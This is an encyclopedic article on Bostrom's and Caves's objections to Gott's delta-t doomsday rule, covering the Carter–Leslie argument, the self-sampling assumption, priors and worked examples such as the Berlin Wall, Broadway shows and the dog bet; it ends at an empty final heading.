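# Bostrom's critique of Gott's delta-t doomsday argument

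## Two doomsday arguments: Gott's and the Carter–Leslie version

The doomsday argument is a probabilistic argument about how long the human species will survive. It treats the reasoner's own place in human history as evidence about how much history is still to come, whereas most forecasts of extinction start from particular dangers, such as nuclear war or an asteroid impact. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott developed one of the two main versions, and the astrophysicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed the other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined both in *Anthropic Bias* (2002) and called Gott's version incorrect.

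Carter found the argument first but did not publish it. Leslie, who had heard rumours of Carter's discovery, set it out in print in 1989. Gott reached his own version independently and published it in *Nature* in 1993.

### Gott's rule

In the summer of 1969 Gott, newly graduated from Harvard, visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. As Gott recounts in *A grim reckoning* (1997), he had no special knowledge of East–West relations and wondered how long the Wall would last. He happened to be there on holiday, so nothing tied his visit to any particular stage of the Wall's life. Gott saw this as a case of the Copernican principle, the supposition that one's location is unlikely to be special. Applied to time, it becomes the temporal Copernican principle, which holds that the moment of observation is not special within the life of the thing observed.

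Gott's name for the reasoning that follows is the delta-t argument. Write A for the present age of the thing, F for the time it has left and T for its total duration, so that T = A + F. Let r = A/T be the fraction of its life that has already passed. If the moment of observation is random, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and there is a 50% chance that it falls between 1/4 and 3/4. At r = 1/4, one quarter of the life is over and three quarters remain, so the future is three times as long as the past. At r = 3/4 the future is a third as long as the past. With 50% confidence, then,

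A/3 < F < 3A.

Scientists more often ask for 95% confidence. That means leaving out the first and last 2.5% of the thing's life, and 2.5% is 1/40. At r = 1/40 the future is 39 times as long as the past, and at r = 39/40 it is 1/39 as long, which gives

A/39 < F < 39A.

Both intervals are cases of one formula. The future is at least Y times as long as the past exactly when r is at most 1/(1+Y). Since r is uniform, this has probability 1/(1+Y), which is Gott's rule. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), the physicist Carlton Caves works through the same derivation and disputes its last step. In that step, Gott takes a probability that holds for a random moment in a life of given length and applies it to a life of unknown length after its age is known.

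The rule needs no input except an age, so its results for quite different things fit in one table:

| Y | Chance of lasting at least Y times the present age again | Berlin Wall (8 years old in 1969) | *Homo sapiens* (200,000 years old) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/39 | 97.5% | 2.5 months | 5,100 years |
| 1/3 | 75% | 2 years 8 months | 67,000 years |
| 1 | 50% | 8 years | 200,000 years |
| 3 | 25% | 24 years | 600,000 years |
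| 39 | 2.5% | 312 years | 7.8 million years |

While visiting the Berlin Wall, Gott told a friend that there was a 50% chance it would last between two years and eight months and 24 years longer. It fell in November 1989, twenty years after the visit and within that interval. One success at even odds is weak evidence for a method, but Gott decided because of it that the idea was worth writing up.

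Gott excludes some cases. A guest at a wedding cannot use the rule to forecast how long the marriage will last, because the guest is there to witness its beginning. The rule also cannot predict the universe's future from its age, because intelligent observers did not appear until long after the Big Bang and so see only part of its history.

Gott applies the rule to the human species. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so with 95% confidence it should last at least another 5,100 years but less than another 7.8 million. He observes that the implied total, between 205,000 and 8 million years, is consistent with how long other species have lasted. *Homo erectus* lasted 1.6 million years, and the average mammal species lasts about 2 million. Under the rule, the chance of extinction within the next 5,100 years is only 1 in 40, and the chance of surviving another million years (Y = 5) is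 1 in 6.

### Counting births instead of years

That forecast is mild only if humanity's age is measured in years. Bostrom argues that years are the wrong unit because the human population has grown. Most of the people who have ever lived did so late in the history of the species, so a person with no other information should expect to be living in one of the crowded centuries rather than in the long, thinly populated ages before them. Bostrom instead measures time with a clock that advances by one unit at each birth, so that a random person is equally likely to be at any position on it.

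This birth clock stood at roughly 60 billion when Bostrom wrote. Dividing and multiplying by 39 gives a 95% interval of 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion births still to come. The number of years this represents depends on future population size and life expectancy. In Bostrom's example, the population levels out at 12 billion with a life expectancy of 80 years, which requires 150 million births a year. Gott's rule gives a 75% chance of fewer than 180 billion further births, which at that rate means a 75% chance that the species ends within 1,200 years. The 95% interval becomes about 10 to 15,600 years, compared with 5,100 to 7.8 million years when Gott's rule is applied to calendar time. With a much smaller population or much longer lives, the same number of births would take far longer, and Bostrom notes that the argument would then be compatible with survival for millions of years.

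Gott also counts people when he considers space travel. He estimates that colonising the whole Galaxy would multiply the human population by about a billion, which would place everyone alive today in roughly the first billionth of all humans. With Y equal to a billion, Gott's rule gives that a probability of about one in a billion, which he accepts as the chance that humanity will colonise the Galaxy. He uses the same reasoning against the hope that some present-day discovery, such as genetic engineering or intelligent machines, will secure a billion-year future. Nearly all the observers in such a future would live after the discovery, so anyone who believes in it has to explain why they are not already one of its products. Gott still thought humanity could act, and he wanted a self-supporting colony on Mars soon.

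### The Carter–Leslie argument

Leslie also assumes that one's position is probably typical. A person living now would be extraordinarily early if the human race spread through the Galaxy and lasted for millions of years, but fairly ordinary if it died out soon, because such a large share of all the people who have ever lived are alive today. Leslie takes this as a reason to expect the race to end sooner than one otherwise would. He calculates how much sooner with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, so the answer depends on what one thought before.

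An urn example, which Gott adapts from Leslie in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), shows how Bayes' theorem works. One urn holds balls numbered 1 to 10 and another holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone picks an urn at random, without knowing which it is, and draws ball number 7. Before the draw, each urn had a probability of 1/2, called its prior probability. The chance of drawing number 7, called the likelihood, is 1/10 for the small urn and 1/1,000 for the large one. Bayes' theorem multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The results are the posterior probabilities, which favor the small urn by 100 to 1.

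In Bostrom's version of the Carter–Leslie argument, total human populations take the place of the urns, and the reasoner's own birth rank takes the place of the ball. Suppose there are only two possibilities:

- H1: there will have been 200 billion humans in total.
- H2: there will have been 200 trillion humans in total.

The reasoner first sets a prior from everything known about the risks humanity faces, leaving aside only his or her own place in the sequence of births. Bostrom calls this the empirical prior. Say it is 5% for H1 and 95% for H2. Then the birth rank comes in, about 60 billion. A random human has one chance in 200 billion of holding that exact rank if H1 is true, and one chance in 200 trillion if H2 is true. The evidence therefore favours H1 by a factor of 1,000, and prior odds of 5 to 95 become 5,000 to 95:

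P(H1 | rank) = 5,000 / (5,000 + 95) ≈ 98%.

An outcome that looked improbable is now close to certain. Bostrom points out that considering only two totals is a simplification and that other priors would give other posteriors. But hypotheses with fewer people always become more probable relative to hypotheses with more, unless the prior rules out all but one of them.

Leslie stresses that the argument shifts the probability of doom but does not prove that doom is near. Someone who started with a prior of one in 10,000 for H1 would end at about 9% and could still expect a long future. The risk is also not fixed, and Leslie hoped that people who accepted the argument would work harder on measures such as nuclear disarmament and early warning of meteors.

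### How the two arguments differ

Under Gott's argument, anyone who accepts that humanity is 200,000 years old and that the present moment is random must be 95% confident that humanity will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years, whatever they thought beforehand about wars or asteroids. The Carter–Leslie argument yields no probability until someone supplies a prior. In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, the philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland say that the Carter–Leslie argument is compatible with a wide range of personal priors, while Gott's doesn't allow them because it already contains the Jeffreys prior, which is meant to express ignorance of how long a thing lasts.

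The Carter–Leslie shift is therefore always towards earlier doom, whereas Gott's rule can move a person either way. Monton and Kierland consider people who see almost no hope of intelligent life on Earth lasting more than a million years. Suppose such a pessimist puts the chance at 1%. To reach a million years, intelligent life would have to last another 800,000, which is four times as long as it has lasted so far, and Gott's rule gives that a probability of 1/5. The pessimist who follows Gott would raise the estimate from 1% to 20%, while one who follows Carter and Leslie would lower it below 1%, provided that a longer future also means more people.

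### The premise behind both

The arithmetic of the Carter–Leslie argument is beyond dispute once the likelihoods are in place. But the likelihoods assume that a person's chance of having a given birth rank is one divided by the total number of humans, and that assumption needs defending. It is obvious for an urn because someone draws a ball at random, whereas nobody drew the reader from a pool of all humans past and future.

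Bostrom's justification is what he calls the self-sampling assumption, or SSA, which says that one should reason as if one were a random member of the set of all observers of one's kind, which he calls the reference class. SSA is only a rule about how confident to be. Gott had written that a person's location among intelligent observers is "picked at random", and Bostrom objects that this suggests a physical lottery for which there is no evidence. Bostrom supports SSA with simple cases. In one, the world consists of a dungeon with a hundred cells, each holding one prisoner, and ninety of the cells are blue on the outside. A prisoner who knows this but cannot see the outside of his own cell should be 90% confident that it is blue, even though no one allotted the cells by chance. Bostrom also argues that cosmology needs something like SSA. In a large enough universe, every possible observation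 is made by somebody, so the mere fact that an observation occurs cannot count for or against a theory, but whether a typical observer would make it can.

Both doomsday arguments rely on SSA. The Carter–Leslie argument uses it to get the likelihoods of one in 200 billion and one in 200 trillion. Gott's argument, as Bostrom restates it, uses SSA to justify treating every position on the birth clock as equally probable.

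Bostrom nevertheless thinks that the Carter–Leslie argument fails, and his objection concerns the reference class. In *Observation Selection Theory*, the tenth chapter of his book, he argues that SSA ignores what a person knows about which moment of his life he is in. Bostrom therefore applies the sampling rule to brief stretches of an observer's life, and allows different stretches to have different reference classes. He illustrates this with an imaginary machine that tosses a fair coin. The machine creates a black-bearded man whichever way the coin falls, and on heads it also creates a white-bearded man. Each man spends an hour in the dark and then an hour in the light, where he can see his beard. The man who finds that his beard is black resembles an early human, since he exists on either outcome. If all the hours of all the men form a single reference class, he should lower his probability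 for heads from 1/2 to 1/3, a doomsday-style shift towards the smaller population. If the hour in which he knows that his beard is black forms its own class, his evidence has probability 1 on either outcome, so his probability for heads stays at 1/2.

Bostrom finds nothing irrational in using the narrower class, and concludes that people are free to reject the doomsday shift. This does not refute the Carter–Leslie argument, because he allows that someone who accepts the consequences may keep using the wide class, and the argument still holds for that person.

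Bostrom's case against Gott does not depend on any of this. He argues that even if SSA applies just as Gott requires, Gott's rule leaves out everything known about a thing except its age.

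## When more is known than the age: Bostrom's objection and Gott's reply

In *The Doomsday Argument*, the sixth chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom bases his objection on the premise that a forecast should use all the relevant evidence the forecaster has. Someone who has evidence beyond a thing's age about how long it will last, but still uses the figure from Gott's rule, will therefore give the wrong probability, except by luck.

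His example is Stonehenge, which Gott also saw for the first time in 1969 and took to be 3,868 years old. Under Gott's rule, the chance that it lasts at least one more year is 1/(1 + 1/3,868), so the chance that it is destroyed within a year is 1 in 3,869, or about 0.026%. Bostrom then supposes that the forecaster belongs to a terrorist group that has explosives ready and plans to blow it up tonight. A conspirator who gives the plan an even chance of working should put the probability of destruction within a year at 50% or more, nearly 2,000 times the rule's figure. The rule still gives 0.026%, because Stonehenge's age is the same. Even someone who has only heard a rumour, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is true and the plot succeeds, should put the probability at about forty times the rule's figure.

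Gott could reply that the night of a planned bombing is not an ordinary moment for Stonehenge, so the case falls outside his rule just as weddings do. But the same problem arises at ordinary moments. Monton and Kierland imagine someone who comes across a marriage by chance when it is one minute old. Nobody invited this person to witness its beginning, yet it would be absurd to give the marriage a 50% chance of ending within the next minute. People know roughly how long marriages last, and that knowledge overrides the rule.

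Caves added further cases in 2000. In one, a person knocks at the wrong house and finds a woman celebrating her 50th birthday. Gott's rule gives her a 50% chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. In another, terrorists lock a prisoner in a room and say that at some point in the next 24 hours they will start a timer, which will release poison gas after 30 minutes. They drug the prisoner, who wakes to find that the timer has been running for 20 minutes. The prisoner knows that the gas will come in exactly ten minutes, but the rule gives a one-in-three chance that it will come sooner and a 2.5% chance that it is still more than 13 hours away.

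Bostrom concludes that Gott faces a dilemma. If Gott applies the rule whenever the moment of observation is ordinary, he has to ignore evidence. If he applies it only when we know nothing relevant except the age, he avoids the counterexamples but gives up most of his own applications, including, in Bostrom's view, the forecast for humanity.

Bostrom was not the first to notice the missing prior. Caves credits a letter by P. Buch, one of three about Gott's article that *Nature* printed in 1994, with showing that Gott's last step needs a prior. Bostrom says in a footnote that he made this objection in a 1997 paper, together with a second one about an observation selection effect, and that Caves later rediscovered both independently. *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (Bostrom 1996) uses the example of a washing machine that may stop at any time to make a point close to the second objection.

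### How widely Gott meant the rule to apply

Caves thinks Gott is on the first horn of the dilemma. He reads the rule as meant to hold whatever else the forecaster knows, since the delta-t argument requires only an ordinary moment. In a second paper on the rule, written in 2008, Caves lists the things Gott had applied it to, including Christianity, the Third Reich, Manhattan, Microsoft, General Motors and Gott himself. Gott was 46.3 years old when his *Nature* article appeared, and the rule gave him a 95% chance of living between 1.2 and 1,806 more years. Caves acknowledges that Gott sometimes urges caution, but thinks the list shows that this caution makes little difference.

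Monton and Kierland call this reading uncharitable because it makes the rule obviously wrong. Anyone who passes a classroom and knows when the class ends can see that the rule does not apply to it. They point out that Gott himself had set limits, most clearly for radioactive decay. In Caves's version, an atom with an average excited lifetime of 20 minutes became excited 15 minutes ago. Gott's rule gives it a 20% chance of staying excited for at least another hour. The physics gives about 5%, and would give the same 5% if the atom had been excited for a second or a day, because such atoms do not age. Gott accepted in 1994 that when the decay rate is known, it determines the forecast and the age is irrelevant. In an interview for Glanz's *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything* (2000), an essay in *The New York Times*, he said the formula is extremely useful where prior information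 is weak.

Monton and Kierland concede that Gott does not always follow this principle. In his 2001 book *Time Travel in Einstein's Universe*, he invites readers to use the formula to forecast the future of their current relationship, though much is known about how long relationships last. Monton and Kierland seem to be right about the principle Gott states, and Caves seems to be right that Gott departs from it in practice. In his 2007 paper, Gott agrees that more evidence makes for a better forecast but holds that the forecast from age alone remains correct, which suggests how he reconciled his principle with his practice.

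### The two telescopes

Gott compares this to locating a source in the sky with two telescopes. An X-ray telescope places the source, with 95% probability, inside a box one degree across. A better telescope later places it, again with 95% probability, inside a box half a degree across. The second result does not make the first one wrong, and the smaller box will often lie inside the larger.

Gott's example is Bill Clinton, who had been president for 127 days when the *Nature* article appeared on 27 May 1993. Gott estimated three intervals for how much longer Clinton would serve. The first uses only the 127 days. The second uses the terms of earlier presidents, and the third adds the constitutional limit of two terms and the historical rates of re-election, death, resignation and impeachment. Clinton left office 2,795 days after the article appeared, which is within all three intervals. The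 last column of the table applies Gott's rule to each interval.

| Evidence used | 95% interval for further days in office | Probability of that interval under Gott's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Age only | 3 to 4,953 | 95% |
| Terms of earlier presidents | 72 to 4,295 | 61% |
| Constitution and historical rates | 226 to 2,796 | 32% |

The intervals do fit inside one another, as Gott says, but their probabilities conflict, so a person with both sets of evidence cannot accept both estimates. Someone who knows the Constitution and the record of past presidents should be 95% confident that Clinton will serve between 226 and 2,796 more days. Gott's rule gives that range only a 32% chance. Most of the difference comes from the chance that Clinton leaves office within 226 days, which Gott's rule puts at 64% and the better estimate puts at no more than 5%.

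Better evidence can also point to a time outside the rule's interval. For Stonehenge, the rule's 95% interval starts 99 years from now, but the conspirator's evidence implies that it will probably be destroyed tonight.

The comparison still holds as a claim about the long run. A telescope whose boxes contain 95% of its sources is reliable, even if a better one exists, and Gott argues that his formula is reliable in the same sense.

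### Shows and world leaders

To support this, Gott checked the formula's coverage, the share of cases in which its interval contains the true value. On the day his article appeared, he telephoned the theatres showing the 44 plays and musicals then open on and off Broadway to ask how long each had been running. When he reported the results in 2007, 40 had closed, all within the 95% limits, and the other four had passed their lower limits. *Marisol* had been open for seven days and ran for another ten. *Cats* had been open for 3,885 days and ran for another 2,663.

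He also reported on the 313 heads of state and government who were in power on the same day. The 95% formula was right for 295 of them and wrong for 17, with one case undecided. That is a success rate of 94.55%, assuming that none of those still in office would serve past the age of 100.

Caves is unimpressed because the intervals are so wide, with an upper limit always 1,521 times the lower one. In 1993 the journal *Nature* was 123 years old, and Gott's interval for its remaining life ran from about three years to 4,800. Caves says that anyone could have written down something similar without analysis. He recommends looking at the chances the rule gives to very long futures. By 30 November 1999 *Cats* had run for 6,263 days, and the rule gave it a one-in-five chance of running for at least another 68.6 years. Gott's later figures show that it closed after another 285 days. That would still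 count as a success for the 95% formula, whose limits for the remaining run were 161 days and 669 years.

Gott's forecast for the Chicago White Sox baseball team raises a similar problem. In 1996 the team had not won the World Series since 1917. Gott gave a 95% chance that it would not win in the next two years but would win before the year 5077, if it still existed. It won in 2005, and Gott counts the forecast as correct. Caves calculates that Gott's rule gave only a 10% chance of a win by 2005. Assuming instead that all major-league teams were equally likely to win each year gives 26%. This crude forecast, which used some knowledge of baseball, did better than Gott's, though both would pass his test.

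### The dog bet

Caves chose to test the rule on dogs because they would not outlive the people running the test. In late 1999 he e-mailed his department at the University of New Mexico to ask who owned a dog. He compiled a list of 24 dogs with their dates of birth, had it notarised and put it in his personnel file.

Under Gott's rule each dog had a 50% chance of reaching twice its present age. Caves picked the six that were over ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not. He gave odds of 2:1 in Gott's favour, so Gott would receive $2,000 for every dog that lived long enough and pay $1,000 for every dog that did not. By his own rule, Gott's expected gain on each dog was

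½ × $2,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $500,

or $3,000 on all six. That is the figure in Caves's 2008 paper; the preprint of his 2000 paper has $6,000, which does not follow from the odds. Gott would have lost money overall only if at least five of the six dogs had died too soon, and his rule gave that a probability of 7/64, about 11%.

Gott turned the bet down, saying "I don't do bets," according to Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000). He also thought this one was biased against him, because his rule applied to a dog picked at random from the whole list. He expected the 95% formula to have been right for about 95% of the 24 dogs once all of them had died. He repeated the point in 2007, saying that the youngest and oldest dogs are "special by definition". He predicted at least 22 successes out of 24. His only doubt was about two puppies, Brandy and Koko, who might live to more than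 39 times their age at the time of the survey.

Caves took the refusal as proof that Gott did not believe his own rule for the dogs. In May and June 2008, Caves contacted the owners again and found that all six old dogs had died, so he would have won all six bets and $6,000.

A refusal to bet is weak evidence of what someone believes, because people decline bets for many reasons. Gott's explanation is better evidence. Caves could pick out the dogs for which the rule was far too optimistic because he knew their ages and roughly how long dogs live. Gott objects to this use of the ages, but his rule cannot make a forecast without an age. He did not pick the Berlin Wall and Stonehenge at random from a list with the ages hidden when he made forecasts for them. Gott also says that the formula should work for the reader's own dog, because that dog is unlikely to be special, but an owner whose dog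 is thirteen already knows that it is old.

### Coverage and confidence in a single case

A simplified example shows how Gott can be right about the whole list while Caves is right about the six dogs. Suppose every dog lives for exactly 12 years, and someone surveys a large number of dogs at a random moment, so their ages are spread evenly from 0 to 12. Half the dogs are under six and will reach twice their present age, as the rule predicts. The 95% interval is correct for every dog aged between 0.3 and 11.7 years, which is 95% of the dogs, as it should be.

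Now suppose a dog's age is known. A four-year-old is certain to reach eight, and an eight-year-old is certain not to reach 16, but the rule gives each a 50% chance of doubling its age. That 50% is an average over dogs of all ages and is not the right probability for a dog of any particular age. The 95% is also an average, since the interval is certain to be right for a four-year-old and wrong for a newborn puppy. Real dogs vary in how long they live, so the true probabilities are less extreme, but they still depend on the dog's age in a way the rule does not capture.

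Gott's own figures for humans fit this pattern. From mortality tables he calculated that the formula would be right for 96% of everyone alive in May 1993. He noted that the success rate was highest for the middle-aged and lower for the very young and the very old. For a baby one month old, the 95% interval ends at 39 months. The formula fails for nearly all babies because they live longer than that, but its successes with the middle-aged offset these failures in the overall rate. Caves imagines a baseball fan telling the parents of such a baby that it has a 2.5% chance of dying before tomorrow's game. The parents would have no reason to believe this, however well the formula did across the whole crowd.

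The tests on shows and leaders therefore support less than Gott claims. They suggest that 27 May 1993 was an ordinary day in the runs of the shows and the careers of the leaders. On such a day, the formula would be right about 95% of the time whether shows typically lasted weeks or decades, because a random moment falls in the middle 95% of a run 95% of the time. The tests do not establish that a show open for a week had an even chance of lasting another week. To test that, Gott would have had to group the shows by age and check each group separately.

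He does cite one study that comes closer, in which Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle examined 2,256 leaders and found that time already spent in power was the best single predictor of how much longer a leader would stay. This supports the idea that a long past goes with a long future, at least for leaders, but not the exact probabilities in Gott's rule. The finding also comes from the records of leaders, which is the kind of evidence Bostrom says a forecaster should use. Among adult dogs and people, by contrast, the old have less time left than the young.

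Statisticians have better methods than Gott's rule when many cases of the same kind are available. Crooked Timber's *Towards a survival analysis for the Copernicans* (2007) compares the Broadway shows to a standard problem in labour economics, inferring how long unemployment usually lasts from how long people have been out of work so far. Solving it takes some technical skill and assumptions about how often new spells of unemployment begin. But an estimate of how long shows usually run can supply the prior that Gott's rule leaves out. His rule is more attractive for a single thing of an unfamiliar kind, where there are no such records and its age may be all that anyone knows.

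## When nothing but the age is known: the prior hidden in Gott's rule

Bostrom's first objection does not apply to someone who knows only a thing's age, because they have no other evidence, such as a mortality table or a bomb plot, to overlook. Gott's rule could still be wrong. Using Bayes' theorem to forecast from an age requires a prior, and a forecaster who knows nothing else has to find one that expresses ignorance.

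### Buch's reconstruction

Buch's 1994 letter about the missing prior also suggested one that would yield Gott's rule. Gott adopted the suggestion in his reply.

In the derivation, as Caves sets it out, the prior for the total duration T is the Jeffreys prior, proportional to 1/T. It makes every tenfold range equally probable, so a thing is as likely to last between one and ten years as between 10 and 100. The likelihood comes from the temporal Copernican principle. If the moment of observation is random within the thing's life, every age from 0 to T is equally probable, so the probability density of the observed age A is 1/T, or zero if T is shorter than A. Multiplying prior and likelihood gives a posterior proportional to 1/T² for all durations from A upwards. Scaled to add up to one, the posterior is A/T², and the probability of a total duration of at least D is A/D. Therefore

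P(T ≥ (1+Y)A) = A / ((1+Y)A) = 1/(1+Y),

which is Gott's rule.

Buch objected that this prior does not sum to one. It gives the same probability to each of infinitely many tenfold ranges, so the total is infinite. Gott answered that the posterior does sum to one, and Caves agrees, though he rejects the rest of the derivation.

The physicist Ken Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, takes Buch's complaint further. If infinitely many ranges share the probability equally, each has a probability of zero. Gott had suggested cutting the prior off at a tiny duration and a huge one, with an upper limit of 10 to the power of 5,000,000 years. About five million tenfold ranges then share the probability, so a new wall has one chance in a million of lasting between one year and 100,000 years. The cut-off hardly affects the forecast for the Berlin Wall once it is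 eight years old, so Gott's arithmetic still holds. But the Jeffreys prior does not describe what anyone who knew what a wall was would have expected when it went up in 1961.

The biostatistician Steven Goodman (1994), in *Future prospects discussed*, another of the letters to *Nature*, objected to deriving any probabilities from ignorance. He traced Gott's argument to the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when nothing favours one over another. The results depend on how one describes the possibilities. Someone who has no idea how many more years *Nature* will be published also has no idea of the cube of that number. Applying Gott's factor of 39 to the cubes and then taking cube roots reduces the factor to about 3.4. The 95% interval for the journal, then 123 years old, becomes 36 to 417 more years instead of 3 to 4,800. (Goodman printed 42 to 483,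 which does not follow from his factor.) Using higher powers narrows the interval as closely as one likes around 123 more years, and using roots widens it towards the whole range from zero to infinity.

Gott replied that some versions of the principle of indifference are sound, including his Copernican principle. He has a good answer on the prior, because the Jeffreys prior keeps its form when one replaces T by its cube or its square root. The likelihood is harder to defend, since it treats moments of ordinary time as equally probable. A tourist's arrival on a random date provides a reason for that assumption. Without a similar reason, the choice of scale is unsettled, and the results for humanity differ greatly depending on whether one counts calendar years or births.

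### Finding the thing in progress

Bostrom's second objection is that the likelihood assumes the observer arrived during the thing's lifetime. In *The Doomsday Argument*, he points out that a person who could have looked before it began or after it ended learns something about how long it lasts from finding it in existence, because an observer is more likely to find a long-lasting thing.

Suppose a wall will stand for either 10 years or 100, with equal prior probability, and someone visits the site on a random date within a much longer period. The visitor is ten times as likely to find the wall standing if it lasts 100 years, so finding it moves the odds to 10 to 1 in favour of 100. The visitor then learns that the wall is eight years old. A standing wall is ten times as likely to be that age if it lasts 10 years, so the odds return to even. Gott leaves out the first of these two updates.

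In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, the seventh chapter of his book, Bostrom states a general principle, the no-outsider requirement, which forbids anyone applying SSA to ignore observers, or moments of observation, that belong in the reference class. He imagines a universe known to contain a million small civilisations of 200 billion people each and a million large ones of 200 trillion each. A person who does not know which kind he belongs to should first notice that the large ones contain a thousand times as many people. He then learns that he is among the first 200 billion members of his own civilisation, which is certain in a small one and has a probability of one in a thousand in a large one. The two factors cancel and leave the empirical prior. Someone who considered only his own civilisation would count only the second factor. For Gott's visitor, the outsiders are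 the moments before the Wall went up and after it came down.

Bostrom would allow Gott's likelihood only if the observation came from a period that begins and ends with the thing observed, however long it lasts. It would be as if someone had first fixed the Wall's whole lifespan and then picked a moment from it for Gott's visit. Gott's actual visit did not meet this condition, because he could just as well have been in Berlin in a year when there was no Wall. Even when the condition holds, the forecaster still needs the Jeffreys prior to get Gott's rule.

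Caves works out the general case. Let w(T) be the prior, and suppose that the thing is equally likely to begin at any time in a very long period. Then

- given that the thing is in progress, the probability of a duration T is proportional to T × w(T);
- given T as well, the probability density of an age A is 1/T, for any A up to T;
- given the age, the probability of T is therefore proportional to w(T), for any T of at least A.

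Learning a thing's age only rules out total durations shorter than that age. Caves adds that this result doesn't require a Copernican principle. The prior already contains the forecaster's judgement of how much longer the thing would last if it reached age eight, and learning that it has reached eight gives no reason to change that judgement.

When only the age is known, Gott's rule requires a prior proportional to 1/T². Under this prior, a thing's risk of ending falls as it ages, from one in eight per year at eight years old to one in 80 per year at 80. The Jeffreys prior, 1/T, no longer gives a forecast, because its total over all lifetimes longer than the present age is infinite.

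Olum finds the same cancellation and credits Buch with noticing it first. He checks it with the example of someone who finds a radioactive nucleus in a laboratory and traces its history. Nuclei with an average lifetime τ have durations distributed as e^(−T/τ). Gott's likelihood alone would change this to (1/T)e^(−T/τ), which makes an early decay too probable. Weighting by T restores the correct distribution. This is strong evidence for the weighting whenever the prior describes all the things of a kind that ever exist.

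### One age and three medians

Bostrom tests the rule on a prior that is uniform up to some maximum. Suppose the maximum is 200 years and the wall is eight years old.

| Reasoning | Probability of T, for T above 8 years | Median total duration | Chance of at least 24 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caves: the visitor could have come too early or too late | constant up to 200 years | 104 years | 87.5% |
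| The visit had to fall within the wall's life | proportional to 1/T up to 200 years | 40 years | 57% |
| Gott's rule | proportional to 1/T², with no maximum | 16 years | 25% |

The first two rows use the same prior and differ only in whether the visitor could have missed the wall. The third row also changes the prior. Gott's rule gives the wall a 4% chance of lasting more than 200 years, which the uniform prior rules out.

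### Geysers and trams

Monton and Kierland defend the rule by imagining a visitor to a park on another planet who knows nothing about geysers. Signs give the age of one geyser as 10 minutes and of another as 10 years. Before reading the signs, the visitor would have made the same forecast for both. Afterwards, it seems natural to expect the older geyser to go on for longer, and the visitor would be astonished if it stopped within the next few minutes.

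Monton and Kierland rely for the exact numbers on the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who proved that only the Jeffreys prior makes forecasts independent of the date and of the unit of time. If the visitor misread the first sign, which gave 10 years instead of 10 minutes, the forecast should keep its numbers and change "minutes" to "years". They concede that such independence is rarely realistic. For instance, anyone who knows that the Sun will burn out has an upper limit on how long any process on Earth can last.

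Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, argued that certain versions of Gott's reasoning conflict with Bayesian conditionalization, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. Monton and Kierland show that the version with the Jeffreys prior is consistent with this rule. At 10 minutes, the geyser has a 50% chance of stopping within the next 10 minutes and a 47.5% chance of stopping between about 20.5 and 800 minutes after it began. If it is still erupting at 20 minutes, conditionalization doubles the second figure to 95%. Applying Gott's rule afresh to a 20-minute-old geyser also gives 95% for that range.

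The geyser example does not settle the dispute with Caves, however. Suppose some geysers last an hour and others a century. The 10-minute-old geyser could be either kind, but the 10-year-old one must be the long-lasting kind. The visitor should therefore expect the older one to continue for longer, even if a geyser's age only rules out total durations shorter than that age.

Monton and Kierland reply more directly to Caves and Olum. They say the Jeffreys prior can describe the things that exist now instead of all the things that ever exist, in which case it already includes the weighting. This works mathematically, because a prior of 1/T² for all things becomes 1/T when weighted by T. Caves accepts that the rule follows if the Jeffreys prior describes things in progress. But the rule then depends on the forecaster's ignorance of scale, and the randomness of the visit no longer supports it.

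Their other replies are that the simple weighting by T would be wrong if all the things in a class exist now, or if people come across such things more often at some stages than at others. Both are possible, but someone who knows either of them knows more than the age.

Gott answers with a puzzle from the statistician Harold Jeffreys. A traveller in an unfamiliar town sees a tram numbered 100 and wonders how many trams the town has, assuming they are numbered from 1 upwards. With the Jeffreys prior and a likelihood of 1/n for a town with n trams, there is a 50% chance of at least 200 trams and a 10% chance of at least 1,000. Caves's reasoning implies that the answer should change if the traveller is in his home town, since more people come from large towns than from small ones. Gott agrees only if the traveller has data on town sizes. In his example, town sizes follow an exponential distribution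 whose average is unknown. Weighting by population changes the distribution for any given average. But if the average also has a Jeffreys prior, the overall distribution for home towns is still proportional to 1/n, and the answer is the same as for a random town.

Gott's calculation is right for home towns, because everyone has one, whether towns are generally large or small. The Berlin Wall is different, because a traveller might have found no wall there. Finding one is evidence that this wall will last long in total and also that such things generally do, but the calculation omits the evidence about such things in general. If it is included, the weighting again cancels the likelihood, and the Jeffreys prior gives no forecast. Gott's claim therefore holds only where the observer was bound to find something of the kind in progress. Bostrom makes a similar allowance in *Invalid Objections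 Against the Doomsday Argument*. If nobody knows what fraction of civilisations are small, the doomsday shift applies again, as a reason to think the fraction is higher than it seemed.

### Two things at once

*Against the Copernicans* (Brian 2007), a post on the Crooked Timber blog, questions whether Gott's rule is consistent by applying it to two things and to the period during which both exist. Imagine a fort that is 30 years old and a bridge that is 10. The period in which both have stood is also 10 years old, so the rule gives it the same chance as the bridge of lasting any further length of time. But the period ends as soon as either structure falls, so it can never outlast the bridge, and the chances can be equal only if the two are certain to end together. The rule therefore implies that the fort is certain to last at least as long as the bridge, merely because it is older.

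The rule also gives conflicting probabilities. It gives the bridge a 1/2 chance of standing for 10 more years and the fort a 3/4 chance. If their fates are independent, the probability that both will still be standing is 3/8, but applying the rule to the period during which both stand gives 1/2.

The argument is valid, and it shows that no one can use Gott's rule for everything that has an age. A defender could reply that the joint period is not a case of ignorance, because we know both its age and that it ends with the first collapse. That reply is awkward for Gott because his own forecast for the Wall was for a joint period. He counts the Wall as ending when it is gone or when nobody is left to observe it, whichever comes first.

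### When a long past goes with a long future

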